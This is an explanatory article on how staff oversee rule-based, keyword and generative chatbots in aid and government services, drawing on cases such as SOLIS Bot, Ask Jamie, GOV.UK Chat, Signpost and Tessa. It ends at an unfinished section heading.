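# Human oversight of chatbots in humanitarian and public services, and what it costs in staff

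## Three kinds of chatbot and the work of overseeing them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person, usually by text in a messaging app or on a website. Aid agencies, advice charities and government departments use chatbots to answer questions about food aid, asylum, health care, benefits and tax. Human oversight is the work staff do to keep the answers correct and to help people the chatbot cannot. Staff write or choose the material behind the answers, approve drafts, read conversations and take over cases. How much of this work a service needs, and when, depends largely on how the chatbot produces its answers.

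A *rule-based chatbot* leads users through menus or if-then steps to answers that staff wrote in advance. A *keyword chatbot* lets users type freely and matches words or phrases in their question to a prewritten answer, sometimes with a trained classifier. A *generative chatbot* generates a new answer each time with a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives.

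### One question, three chatbots

In a hypothetical case, a refugee buys her groceries with a card that an aid agency tops up every month. One morning the card stops working at the shop, and she asks the agency's chatbot why. The agency has taken her household off its list after a review, and she has thirty days to appeal.

A rule-based chatbot might show her four buttons: next top-up, nearest shop, lost card, forgotten PIN. None of them fits. She may give up, or press "lost card" and get accurate instructions for replacing a card she still has. Staff wrote every answer, so none of the text is invented, but they did not foresee her situation. Sometimes the buttons don't appear at all. The World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, tested a chatbot called Food Bot with refugees in Kenya and displaced people in Nigeria. Many of them used a light version of Facebook Messenger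 or a web browser to save on data. *Food Bot and the AIDA Chatbot Builder* (2018), a case study from the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL), reports that the multiple-choice buttons did not appear for these users.

With a keyword chatbot she can write "my food card is dead". The simplest version looks for listed words such as "card" or "PIN". A classifier is a statistical model that developers train on example questions. It scores how well each stored answer fits the new question and returns the best one, or a request to rephrase if no score is high enough. If developers lower that threshold, fewer people are left without an answer, but more get a wrong one. Here the word "card" could bring up the text on forgotten PINs. That text is accurate and staff approved it, but it does not answer her question. She cannot easily tell, because advice to reset a PIN sounds like a diagnosis. Spelling mistakes,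 slang and dialect make such mismatches more likely. IFRC's *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a study for the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, gives the example of a bot that recognises "why?" but not "how come?". Many users also write statements rather than questions, which many of the sector's bots could not interpret.

A generative chatbot would probably interpret "my food card is dead" correctly. It might reply, in kind and grammatical sentences, that the agency is updating its payment system and the card will work again within 48 hours. No such update exists. The model has produced the sort of sentence that often follows such a question. Pierluigi, de France and Weiss, in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*, attribute both the flexibility and the errors of these models to the same training, and warn that a fluent and convincing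 reply may still be inaccurate. The invented reply is probably the most harmful of the three, because it gives her a reason to wait while the thirty days run out. A true reply that left out the appeal could harm her just as much.

Many organisations therefore try to restrict the model to documents they have chosen. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation*. Staff assemble a knowledge base of scripts, articles or other documents, and software typically splits it into short passages. When someone asks a question, the system searches for the passages that best match it and sends them with the question to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. If someone asks about the food card, such a system might find the agency's page on blocked cards, list the common causes and give the address of the card office.

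Each step can still fail. The page may be out of date, or the search may return the rules of a programme in a neighbouring country. The model may leave the appeal deadline out of its summary, or fill a gap in the passages with a guess. Pierluigi and colleagues warn that retrieval alone does not guarantee an accurate answer, or a suitable one in a sensitive situation.

No document would settle the matter for this woman anyway, because the reason her card failed is in her case file, which a general information chatbot cannot open. Sportellino, a chatbot for migrants in Italy described in Global Voices' *‘Sportellino’ is an AI chatbot who helps migrants navigate the maze* (2026), has this limit. It combines a language model from the European company Mistral with a knowledge base of official sources and information that professionals have validated, and it had reached about 10,000 users by March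 2026. It is anonymous by design and never asks for sensitive data. A chatbot like this can explain how residence permits work but not what has happened to one person's application. The best reply the refugee could get from any of the three chatbots is a short list of possible causes and a quick referral to someone who can look at her file.

### The 2023 typology and what organisations use now

The IFRC study uses a different set of classes, and its date matters for anyone who relies on it. The Engine Room, a research organisation, carried it out between October 2022 and February 2023. Its researchers interviewed 11 communications specialists, programme officers, developers and technologists, and the federation circulated a short survey that drew five responses. These people commissioned, built or advised on chatbots, in several cases their own. The researchers did not interview users, and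 they listed user feedback among the subjects for future work. The study is good evidence of the kinds of problem practitioners met, but it cannot show how common those problems were, because The Engine Room did not count wrong answers or staff hours.

The Engine Room sorted the chatbots it found into simple, mid-level and sophisticated. Part of its description of the simple and mid-level classes comes from an earlier review, Misiura and Verity's *Chatbots in the humanitarian field* (2019), which began partly as a product review but changed direction because there was so little field data. The Engine Room also interviewed Misiura and Verity, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

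*Simple* chatbots follow a set script and correspond to rule-based ones. The Engine Room's example is Food Bot, which asked people fixed questions on Facebook Messenger and stored their replies for staff to read. It mainly collected information about food security, though users could also look up local food prices. A message about a broken food card would have waited until somebody read it. Bauer, Casarin and Clough, in *Our Experiment Using Facebook Chatbots to Improve Humanitarian Assistance*, expected the bot to receive large volumes of free text.

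The tests changed Food Bot a good deal. Refugees at a migrant centre in Rome asked for plainer wording. They also wanted the bot to cope with misspellings, which were very common, so developers added some language processing. Food Bot, the standard example of a simple chatbot, was therefore not purely rule-based. In Kenya, staff posed as the bot and sent predetermined replies by hand, then used the transcripts to improve its wording and the order of its questions. DIAL records that by mid-2017 the World Food Programme and its technical partner had concluded that a single bot could not serve every country, and they turned to a tool that let each country office build its own.

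Most of the chatbots that The Engine Room discussed were *mid-level*, or keyword-based. Its example is Uji, which Translators without Borders (now CLEAR Global) built for the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2020. People sent questions about COVID-19 in French, Lingala or Congolese Swahili and received an answer in the same language. According to a country brief by Translators without Borders (2020), the answers came from approved messages on COVID-19 and later Ebola, with weekly updates. *Conversations with chatbots*, Translators without Borders' own account of the tests, quotes a tester who said it was "getting harder to get an answer that doesn't match the question". The tester meant this as praise, but mismatched answers are the typical fault of keyword chatbots. Nearly 70% of the users who answered a satisfaction survey found the information useful. The number of respondents is not given,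 and the figure does not show whether the answers were correct.

The Engine Room calls chatbots *sophisticated* if they use machine learning to handle more complex exchanges and to improve with use. This class overlaps with the mid-level one, since The Engine Room credits both with natural language processing, meaning software that handles human language. ChatGPT appeared while the research was under way, and the study describes no service in which a large language model writes the answers. Its example of a sophisticated chatbot is one that the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a network of aid organisations, created in 2020 to relieve a call centre in Libya. The World Food Programme, which leads the network, published an account of that project that includes the view that no single big machine-learning model could answer every question. What the study's interviewees said about staff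 work therefore mostly concerns answers that people had written in advance. Staff read transcripts of those chats to find needs that the bot had missed, whereas staff overseeing a generative chatbot must also check for false statements.

Organisations now run all three kinds, and some have deliberately stayed with prewritten text. Pierluigi and colleagues describe two examples. Clara, the American Red Cross chatbot, follows decision trees and uses no generative AI. Solidarités International, a French aid organisation, rejected generative AI for direct contact with users of its SOLIS bot in Lebanon, and its staff write and validate the messages. Other organisations use language models for direct contact or back-office work. The International Rescue Committee has piloted AI agents in eight countries, some for staff and some for the public. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, uses a system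 called CareLine to spot duplicate inquiries and sort the rest, while staff deal with people's specific needs.

Many services combine methods. One may open with a menu, let a language model answer general questions and keep fixed wording for emergencies. Signpost, the International Rescue Committee's information service, has been piloting an agent in Mexico since July 2026. *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026), published by Cisco, which funds the work, reports that the agent answers some messages itself, flags some of its answers for later review and passes the most sensitive cases straight to staff. For oversight, how a service produced a particular answer therefore matters more than how the whole service is labelled.

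### What staff do, and when they can do it

One respondent to The Engine Room's survey described adequate oversight as the work of a staff member who can "manage, address or refer select messages that require follow up". That work consists of three tasks. *Monitoring* means watching users' questions and the chatbot's replies for errors and people at risk. *Correcting* means fixing a wrong answer, both for the person who received it and in the material that produced it. *Escalating* means transferring a conversation from the chatbot to a person, or from one staff member to a more specialised one. In the food-card case, a monitor might notice forty similar questions in a morning, a content editor would rewrite the PIN answer, and a caseworker would open the woman's file before her time to appeal ran out.

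Staff can act at four points. *Before the conversation*, they prepare the answers or the knowledge base and test the chatbot, as the Food Bot team did when its members played the part of the bot themselves. This protects every later user, but only against problems someone has anticipated.

A staff member can read a draft answer and accept or correct it *before it is sent*. Signpost (2023) required this for any generated text because an incomplete answer misinforms people just as a wrong one does. Users never see the mistakes that the staff member catches, but they have to wait until someone is free to read the draft.

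*During the conversation*, staff can take over when the user asks for a person or software raises an alarm. Practitioners in the IFRC study recommended that bots refer people to further help when a message contains words that signal immediate danger. They also wanted users to know that they were talking to a bot. Users who think they are already talking to a person have little reason to ask for one. One communications expert in the study estimated that only about a third of users clearly understood that they were talking to a bot, and most of the rest found out when it kept repeating its questions.

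*Afterwards*, staff can read conversations, send corrections to people who received a wrong answer and fix the source of the error. Uji flagged inputs it didn't recognise, and its team regularly sorted and analysed them, according to the Translators without Borders leaflet *Chatbots against COVID* (2020). A case summary on the World Health Organization's page *Chatbots against COVID-19* (2022) stresses that these questions also helped aid organisations see what information people lacked. Later checks matter more when nobody reads the answers before users do, as with GOV.UK Chat, the British government's generative chatbot, but users may already have acted on an answer by the time staff check it.

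The kind of chatbot changes what staff have to do at each point:

| When staff act | Rule-based chatbot | Keyword chatbot | Generative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Write every option and answer | Write the answers; collect the ways in which people phrase each question | Choose and update the documents; write instructions for the model; test it on sample questions |
| Before an answer is sent | Nothing new to read, since the text is fixed | Check, if at all, that the answer fits the question | Check each statement in the draft, and look for what is missing |
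| During the conversation | Take over when no option fits | Take over after failed matches or a danger word | Take over after an alarm or a request, including when the chatbot's replies sound confident |
| Afterwards | Find where people leave the menu | Read unrecognised questions and look for wrong matches | Compare answers with the documents and with the user's situation |

Software can count the questions a chatbot fails to recognise. But when a chatbot matches a question to the wrong answer or makes up a fluent one, the log entry usually looks like any other answered question, so someone has to read it to find the error.

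### Why a closed conversation is not a success

Companies often judge a customer-support chatbot by how many conversations it finishes without a member of staff, and how fast. This makes some sense in a shop, where a dissatisfied customer can complain, return the goods or buy elsewhere, but the refugee with the food card usually has no second agency to turn to. Annan (2026), head of research at the International Rescue Committee, argues in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* that people in crisis are the least able to refuse a technology, dispute its mistakes or go elsewhere. If the woman receives the text about PINs and stops writing, a commercial dashboard would record a quick, cheap, completed conversation, even though she still cannot buy food.

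Messages outside a chatbot's purpose are also more serious for a humanitarian organisation than for a retailer, which can ignore them. In the IFRC study, an organisation that had set up a bot against COVID-19 rumours found that many people were using it to ask for food aid, which the organisation was not in a position to provide. Users of another bot reported dangerous situations to it, though it was not designed for that. Many of The Engine Room's interviewees considered it a priority to answer people individually when the bot had failed them, even though several said that chatbots had created new manual work for staff.

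A significant share of those who used the SOLIS bot in Lebanon preferred it to human staff on certain topics, which Pierluigi and colleagues read as a sign of trust in the organisation behind it. They still hold that a humanitarian worker must remain within reach when a request concerns a right, protection or a sensitive situation. Under that rule, a question about a stopped food card may well require access to a worker and one about shop opening hours would not, although the two can look much alike when they arrive.

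People may send a chatbot few messages because they lack phones, not because they are content. DIAL reports that when the Food Bot team visited Kakuma, a long-established refugee camp in Kenya, 90% of households there had access to a phone. In nearby Kalobeyei, a newer settlement where recent arrivals lived, fewer than 20% did. Staff who judged a chatbot there by its transcripts alone would have heard very little from the newest arrivals.

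## Preparing and updating what the chatbot may say

Staff have the most time to check an answer before users start asking questions. They can approve the exact wording of answers in a rule-based or keyword chatbot, but in a generative chatbot they can approve only the documents and instructions that the language model will use to compose its answers. The work continues after launch because benefit rates, office hours and appeal deadlines change, and the chatbot will keep giving the old ones until someone updates the underlying material.

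### Writing and validating a script

Teams building a rule-based chatbot usually begin with a tree of choices. For each end point, someone drafts a message, a colleague who knows the programme's rules checks it, and a translator puts it into the other languages. A menu with four options at each of three levels leads to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 answers, so for a service in three languages, staff must validate 192 texts, not counting the menus. But the number is finite, so staff can click through every path before launch and read everything a user could see.

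They lose that advantage once users can type, because a stored message that is harmless in itself can be the wrong reply to what someone has written. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Tessa, a scripted chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and images in the media. One prompt asked users to name a few things that made them feel good about themselves. When someone wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, the stored reply urged them to keep recognising their great qualities. Another user recalled feeling best about their body when underweight, and Tessa responded with praise.

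The team found such errors by reading transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. Seven reviewers read 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with some 105,000 messages from the chatbot. This took at most 60 hours in total, or about four seconds per user comment. They could read so fast partly because they already knew the chatbot's lines. The total excludes eight one-hour meetings (another 56 staff hours if all seven attended) and the time spent making the changes and writing the original script.

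They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and wrote separate replies for positive, negative and uncertain comments. From 10 March 2020, they reviewed 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. The reviewers judged their own corrections and had no fixed standard for what counted as a problem, so the improvement is believable but its size is uncertain.

In the exchange about great qualities, Tessa's misplaced praise was a standard line in its script. The chatbot's proprietary AI algorithm classified the tone of a comment to help select a suitable prewritten reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites the exchange as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it contained this algorithm, but that seems to misplace the fault. Scripted chatbots are still used in this field. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot,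 JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among survey respondents with a rule-based chatbot in everyday use.

### Adding phrases and retraining the matching

A keyword chatbot also needs validated answers, plus a collection of the ways people ask for them. For the refugee's blocked food card, staff might list "card declined", "shop refused my card" and "my food card is dead", add dialect words and common misspellings, and retrain the classifier. If "card not working" appears under both blocked cards and forgotten PINs, the classifier can no longer separate the two, so staff need to rerun their old test questions whenever they add phrases.

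In October 2021, Ask Jamie, the chatbot on the website of Singapore's Ministry of Health, matched questions with the wrong answers. When someone said their daughter had tested positive for Covid and asked what to do, it recommended condoms or abstinence for the duration of a partner's pregnancy. It answered a question about where to get a rapid antigen test with a list of places that offer the polio vaccine. The ministry acknowledged "misaligned" replies and disabled the chatbot on 4 October to check the system (Malay Mail, 2021, carrying a report from the Singapore newspaper TODAY). Mandy How (2021), in *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions*, reports that screenshots of similar replies were circulating on WhatsApp.

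Both replies read like sound advice on another subject, which suggests that the fault lay in the matching rather than the writing. The ministry gave no cause in its statement. Staff may have stored too few Covid phrasings, or the classifier may have given too much weight to words such as "tested positive". The users were not at fault. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech, 2019), which ran Ask Jamie for about 70 public websites, had advised people to keep their questions short because the chatbot looked for keywords, and the question about the daughter was nine words long.

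Agencies also shared answers. GovTech's *'Ask Jamie' Virtual Assistant* gives the example of a visitor to the land authority's website who asks about school registration and gets the education ministry's answer. An editor who had validated every text written by their own agency might therefore not have seen every answer its visitors could get.

GovTech has since moved to a new platform called VICA. GovTech's *Admin Console Guide* (2023) describes how officials edit its chatbots. An editor writes a question and its answer. For dialogues with several steps, GovTech recommends at least ten example phrases for each *intent*, meaning something a user may want. Edits stay in draft until someone publishes them.

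After launch, editors work through two lists. One contains questions the chatbot could not match, which often point to a missing answer. The other contains matched questions, and editors start with the lowest confidence scores, because mismatches are most likely there. But a mismatch can also have a high score, which puts it far down the list, where a busy editor may never get to it.

Software now helps staff prepare example phrases. GovTech's *VICA* describes a function that generates variations of each question for staff to validate and flags questions that may conflict. For simple questions and answers, the 2023 version of the platform no longer needed example phrases, because it used an OpenAI model to compare the meaning of sentences. GovInsider's *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?* describes a plan to move all government chatbots to large-language-model engines by the end of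 2023. The model described in the guide selected among answers that staff had written rather than generating its own, though GovTech cautioned that a vague question could produce an unexpected match.

The platform now combines language matching with generative AI, according to GovTech's *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)*, and its chatbots receive more than 800,000 queries a month. An agency told that its chatbot "uses a language model" has to ask whether the model selects the answer or writes it.

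### SOLIS Bot in Lebanon

Solidarités International was assisting around 100,000 displaced Syrians at more than 3,000 sites in Lebanon. Its telephone hotline was often busy, and one staff member described having three officers for 300 sites. In October 2020 the organisation launched SOLIS Bot, a WhatsApp chatbot built with grants from the GSMA, the mobile network operators' trade association, which distributed British aid money.

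Staff began by holding focus groups, visiting sites to learn what people wanted to know, and writing the content in Arabic that would make sense to speakers of the Syrian dialect. François-Xavier Dosogne, the organisation's information management coordinator, describes this work in GSMA's *In conversation with Solidarités International*. According to GSMA's *SOLIS Bot*, a summary of the project's results, 179 service users helped design the content. The bot led people through a decision tree to messages that staff had written and validated. Developers also connected it to the organisation's case-management software so users could receive updates on their own requests.

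During the grant period, Solidarités added two functions that made the bot less purely rule-based. Of the first users, 19% found the bot a less convenient way to ask for help because they lacked the reading or writing skills. Staff also realised that most people used WhatsApp for voice messages, so they added a module that turns voice notes into text and the replies into speech.

The other addition was natural language understanding, which matched whatever a user said or wrote to a single keyword. Each keyword led to one fixed message. Dosogne gives the example of a request for the Red Cross's phone number, which people may phrase in hundreds of ways. When a phrase led to the wrong message, or to none, a community manager could correct the match by hand on a management screen. The same person revised the bot's language and introduced emojis and recorded voice notes in dialect.

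Acland and Willitts-King (2023), who both worked for the GSMA programme that funded the bot, write in *Mobile phones for participation* that it learns from its users. Their yes-or-no replies to the question "Was this content useful?" help to improve the matching. This learning affected which message a user received, but staff still controlled the text of the messages. The replies are least reliable for catching wrong instructions, which matter most to catch, because a user may well press "yes" if the instructions are clear.

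Solidarités chose to keep its prewritten messages for direct contact after generative models became available. Pierluigi and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexible wording and advance control over the information. The American University of Beirut, by contrast, developed a health chatbot on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, after a needs assessment in Lebanon and Jordan. Its developers rely on instructions to the model, testing and human oversight to limit invented answers, and they can update the chatbot's information quickly during an outbreak. With SOLIS Bot, staff have to write a new message for each new kind of question, but they know in advance what the bot will say.

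The results for September 2020 to March 2022 mostly cover use and convenience. The bot interacted with 40,965 people and received 18,763 requests and complaints. An outside firm, The Research People, evaluated the project with user surveys, interviews and focus groups. Of those who had used the bot to get information, 84% found it more convenient than earlier channels, as did 81% of those who had used it to request assistance. Solidarités put the average response time for information requests at 3 minutes 20 seconds, down from four and a half hours. None of these figures measures how often the message answered the question.

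The GSMA gave £86,642 to develop and test the bot, and a further £50,000 to adapt it to the pandemic and pay for the voice and language functions. The total of £136,642 is about £7.30 for each of the 18,763 requests.

This figure is grant money per request, and the full cost was probably higher. Twilio, which supplied the messaging platform, gave free credits at first and then charged. Staff still had to act on the requests. When a man in Bebnine asked the bot about a missing water delivery, the Solidarités team called him the next day to say it had contacted the trucking company. The grants do not show what such work cost, and they do not cover upkeep after March 2022.

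Other considerations would lower the figure. Part of the money bought software that four other organisations in Lebanon later used. Dividing the cost by the number of requests also leaves out the bot's mass warnings about fraudsters and the survey replies it collected. The count of requests may also be too low. Dosogne gave a total of 18,760 while the project was still running, only three fewer than the GSMA's total for the whole period, so the GSMA may have published an earlier count.

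In interviews, staff also worried about turnover and about how to keep enthusiasm, digital skills and knowledge of the system within the team. The GSMA concluded that the bot would need continuing maintenance, with money and technical skills set aside for it, and that new staff would need training. If the only person who knows why a phrase leads to a particular message leaves, their successor may be afraid to change it.

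Solidarités International later advertised a six-month internship to support the bot's users in Lebanon, Ukraine and Haiti, produce tutorials and build an internal wiki. Although the intern will also leave, the wiki is a sensible response to turnover.

### Choosing sources for a generative chatbot

Choosing sources for a generative chatbot can be a large job. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, began with more than 700,000 pages. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, software removes whole documents if their *metadata* (labels such as the type of document) suggest that they contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot. The system then splits the remaining pages, about 100,000, at their headings into about 700,000 passages.

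The filter is mainly meant to protect personal data, so a page can pass it and still be a poor source. GDS therefore added a second control, which it describes in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Its specialists in content design and information architecture reviewed every type of document on the site and gave each type a weight. When a user asks a question, the search ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, then adjusts the order with these weights so that more current and relevant material rises. For instance, a current guidance page might move above an old news item about the same benefit.

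GDS then instructs the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance, follow the site's style and cite the pages it used. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the model should give a partial answer. The team also decided in advance how the system should handle greetings, requests for advice and harmful questions, and added automated checks before and after the model writes. GDS also tests the answers, because instructions make the desired behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it.

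Editors have less control over individual answers with this arrangement. On VICA, an official who finds a badly answered question can write a new answer for it the same afternoon. GDS rules out fixing answers one at a time because its chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages, and every change has to work across all of them. If an answer is wrong, staff can correct the page behind it, or change the search or the instructions and then check whether other answers have changed.

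An aid agency or advice charity has fewer documents than GOV.UK, but they are often less organised. GOV.UK labels its pages consistently, whereas a charity may have three versions of the same leaflet in a shared folder. Someone has to decide which version to use, which country it applies to and who will keep it up to date. RSN's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* draws on a prototype designed to use a language model to give legal information to asylum-seekers in Turkey, and concludes that responsible use needs significant investment.

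### When a rule changes on a Monday

Suppose the agency that runs the food card shortens the time to appeal from thirty days to fourteen. The new rule takes effect on a Monday and applies to decisions made from that day on. People who received a decision the week before still have thirty days.

In a rule-based chatbot, an editor has to find every message that mentions the deadline. There may be three messages in three languages, so nine texts to change, and someone has to re-record any voice notes. The editor probably also needs to add a step that asks for the date of the decision. A programme officer approves the wording and someone publishes it. If the editor overlooks a message, everyone who follows that path will read the old deadline, but the error is the same each time, so staff who find it can fix it permanently.

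With a keyword chatbot, one stored answer may serve hundreds of phrasings, so an editor may have to change only that text. The main danger is duplicate answers. If two colleagues wrote similar answers about appeals and an editor changes the deadline in only one, a user's choice of words will determine which deadline they read. GovTech advises editors to consider merging such pairs. On VICA, the public also can't see a corrected answer until someone publishes the draft. News of the change will bring new questions, such as "is it true I only have two weeks?", and staff may have to add phrases to match them during the first days.

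The owner of a source page updates a generative chatbot's answers by changing the page, because there are no stored answers to edit. The new version then has to reach the index that the chatbot searches. On GOV.UK this happens automatically, because the publishing system sends each page to the index whenever an editor publishes or updates it. A charity that uploaded a folder of documents in January may have no such link, so its chatbot could keep using the January copy after staff had corrected the website.

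Old pages can cause wrong answers even when the index is up to date. Last year's leaflet may still be online under the heading "How long do I have to appeal?", and the refugee asks almost exactly that. The search ranks the leaflet above the new page because the new page gives the deadline in its fourth paragraph. Using the old passage, the model tells her that she has thirty days and links to an official document. An automated check that only compares answers with the retrieved passages would miss the error, because the answer matches its source.

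If the search finds both documents, the model may give either deadline, or both without explaining whom each one covers. Weighting search results by date and document type reduces this risk if the documents are labelled correctly, but removing the leaflet from the knowledge base is safer.

Staff have to update their tests as well. GDS keeps sample questions with an ideal answer for each, and if an ideal answer still contains the old deadline, a correct reply will look like an error. After the edit, staff can ask about appeals in twenty different ways and read the replies. If all twenty are right, they have good reason for confidence, but someone who asks later could still get a wrong answer.

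### When the supplier changes the chatbot

These routines depend on staff knowing which kind of chatbot they have. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had funded Tessa's development, said it had not known which kind Tessa was. NEDA was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and promoting Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, asked the chatbot how it supported people with such disorders. It soon gave her weight-loss advice, including a weekly target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots, according to WYSU's public-radio report *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

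The researchers had tested a version with prewritten replies. Cass, the company that operated Tessa free of charge, had since added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the feature was part of a 2022 systems upgrade and was covered by NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

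WYSU's account does not settle the dispute, but in both versions the months of transcript review had covered a different chatbot from the one Maxwell used. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the new feature earlier in 2023, but Thompson could not identify the incident. If Rauws is right, there was a warning before Maxwell's conversation.

A contract can require a supplier to give notice before it changes how a chatbot produces answers. The supplier may fail to do so, so the organisation also needs to test the live service regularly with its own questions. A few questions about dieting would probably have exposed Tessa's new feature, because a scripted chatbot's replies all appear in its script, and staff could have seen that the new ones did not.

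In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who heads another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones such as fruit. The message soon disappeared. Rauws said the message was part of the prewritten text and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original design, denied that her team had written it. A dated list of every message, with the name of the person who approved it, would have settled the dispute.

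## Staff approval before an answer is sent

A generative chatbot writes each answer after the user asks a question, so staff cannot approve a complete list of messages in advance. If an organisation wants staff to read the exact words a user will receive, they have to read each draft before it is sent. This arrangement, *approval before sending*, gives staff the closest control they can have over a generative chatbot, but it takes staff time on every message.

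### From question to approved answer

If the refugee with the blocked food card writes to a service that works this way, the system searches the knowledge base and the language model drafts a reply. Before any reply is sent, a moderator sees her question, the draft and links to the pages it is based on. The draft gives a likely cause, a thirty-day limit for appeals and the address of the card office.

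The moderator can accept the draft, edit it, or reject it and write another. In this case the link leads to last year's leaflet, from before the time limit for appealing new decisions fell to fourteen days. A moderator who knows about the change will correct the sentence or ask the woman when she received her decision, but one who only checks the draft against the leaflet will send it, and the woman may miss her deadline. A draft that left out the appeal altogether would be even harder to notice, because every sentence in it would be true.

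Staff approval before sending is useful mainly for generative chatbots. A team with 192 scripted texts reads each one once, however many people use the chatbot. Approving the same text again each time it is sent would make users wait longer and hardly make them safer. A keyword chatbot also sends texts that staff have already approved, but it may choose the wrong one. A moderator could confirm the choice in a few seconds, and a service might reasonably ask for this when the classifier's score is low. With a generative chatbot, staff can't read the answers in advance, so the amount of reading grows with the number of messages.

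Software can do some of the checking before a moderator sees the draft. Signpost AI's *A Non-Technical Explainer* uses the example of a man in Baghdad who asks how to get a passport. The system searches almost 30,000 Signpost articles and sends the passages it finds to the language model, along with 166 written rules. Under one of these rules, the model must reply that it has no answer if no article contains one. A smaller program then compares the draft with 58 further rules and rewrites or removes whatever breaks them. The finished answer lists its sources at the bottom.

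Many of these rules concern conduct, such as not promoting violence and showing understanding of cultural differences. A polite, well-sourced answer that gave last year's deadline would probably comply with all 58. Signpost AI warns against relying blindly on the model's output and lists wrong answers and too much empathy among the chatbot's faults.

### The Signpost pilots

The International Rescue Committee tested having staff approve a chatbot's answers before they were sent, in several countries. The reviewers were Signpost's moderators, now called digital community liaisons. They answer people individually on social media, and Signpost's *Your Role as a Digital Community Liaison* lists their main sources as the local website, a map of services, earlier posts and answers that colleagues have given them.

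Signpost's planning documents describe the difficulties these moderators faced. The moderators knew only part of a very large library and might cite out-of-date pages. Messages came in bursts, often outside office hours. When the library didn't cover a question, the moderator had to wait while editors wrote something. Signpost therefore planned a chatbot that would suggest replies to moderators inside Zendesk, its customer-service software. The team built a prototype between February and April 2024 and started the pilot that August.

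By November the project was operating in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy and responding in 11 languages, as Beaty reported in *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). *AI that Works for All* (2026), a report by data.org, one of the funders, adds Mexico and Libya to the pilot countries and puts the number of people served at 9,202. The languages added during the grant included Dari, Pashto, Urdu and Hausa. Requiring staff approval makes adding languages harder, because a draft in Dari needs a moderator who reads Dari well enough to notice wrong or rude sentences.

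Signpost AI defined a good answer by four criteria, based mainly on its principles for human moderators. A *trauma-informed* answer uses a suitable amount of supportive language and matches the person's tone. A *client-centred* answer deals with that person's main concern in simple words and does not just paste in an article. A *safe* answer protects confidentiality, leaves out opinions and stereotypes, and redirects the person to an expert when the case requires one. An answer that *manages expectations* is open about what the chatbot and other organisations can do, and suggests steps without ordering anyone to take them.

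The team added the criterion on expectations after its protection officers noticed that the chatbot was giving people commands in an authoritative tone. Signpost prefers wording such as "Reaching out to X organization would be a good first step". The wording matters because someone may have a good reason to avoid a particular office, and the chatbot lacks that information.

The four criteria do not include accuracy. The team considered it, along with speed and client satisfaction, and found that the four already covered some of these ideas. A reply to the refugee could be kind, simple, confidential and modest and still give the wrong deadline. A reviewer would presumably fail it as unsafe, but Signpost's definition of safety does not mention false information.

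The International Rescue Committee reports that in the early pilots, drafts met quality standards about 75% of the time and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. It concluded that staff still had to review answers before sharing them. In the same account, it does not say how many drafts were scored, by whom, in which countries or languages, or by which standard. The standard was probably the four criteria. If so, some drafts that failed may have been accurate but in the wrong tone, and some that passed may have contained factual errors.

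The productivity figure is even harder to interpret. Jan's *5 Key Learnings from Our AI2AI Challenge Awardees*, a progress report for data.org, mentions survey data from pilot locations showing "as much as a 66% efficiency gain". The productivity figure may be this result, rounded. If so, it could describe the best location rather than the average, and it could be based on staff survey answers rather than timed work. At the time of the progress report, the project had served 951 people.

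Neither organisation says whether the gain means more questions answered per hour or less time spent on each question. If moderators answered 70% more questions per hour, the time per question fell by about 41%. If they needed 66% less time per question, they could answer almost three times as many per hour. Signpost's plan for early 2025 included a baseline analysis of how moderators worked and how long they took, due six months after the pilot had begun, so the team may not have measured these times before the chatbot was introduced.

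The same plan also included an automatic evaluation tool, so that people would no longer have to evaluate every inquiry. The target was to cut the time people spent on evaluation by 80%. Staff were apparently scoring answers as well as approving them. If the 70% excludes the hours spent scoring, the gain for the whole team was smaller.

### How far Signpost has moved to direct answers

Signpost planned from the start to consider letting the chatbot answer some people without a moderator. For 2025, it planned to review where the pilot's answers had failed, classify the possible harms, and set standards for when the AI should respond and when it should defer to a moderator. A framework for a go/no-go decision was due in March 2025 and a final report in April. The planning page lists this work as about a third complete and does not record the decision.

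Some of the International Rescue Committee's AI agents, including the one in Mexico, now deal with users directly. In July 2026, the month the Mexico pilot began, the International Rescue Committee (2026) still described Signpost's AI as a support for human moderators. Both arrangements are evidently in use, but the committee does not give the share of messages sent without approval, or the percentage of an agent's drafts that must be usable before it can deal with users directly.

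Signpost's director, Andre Heller, says the organisation merged his technical team with another because funding fell and other parts of the organisation wanted AI. He also says that AI became much more reliable in 2025. The 75% figure comes from early pilots, so a service starting now would probably get a higher share of usable drafts.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

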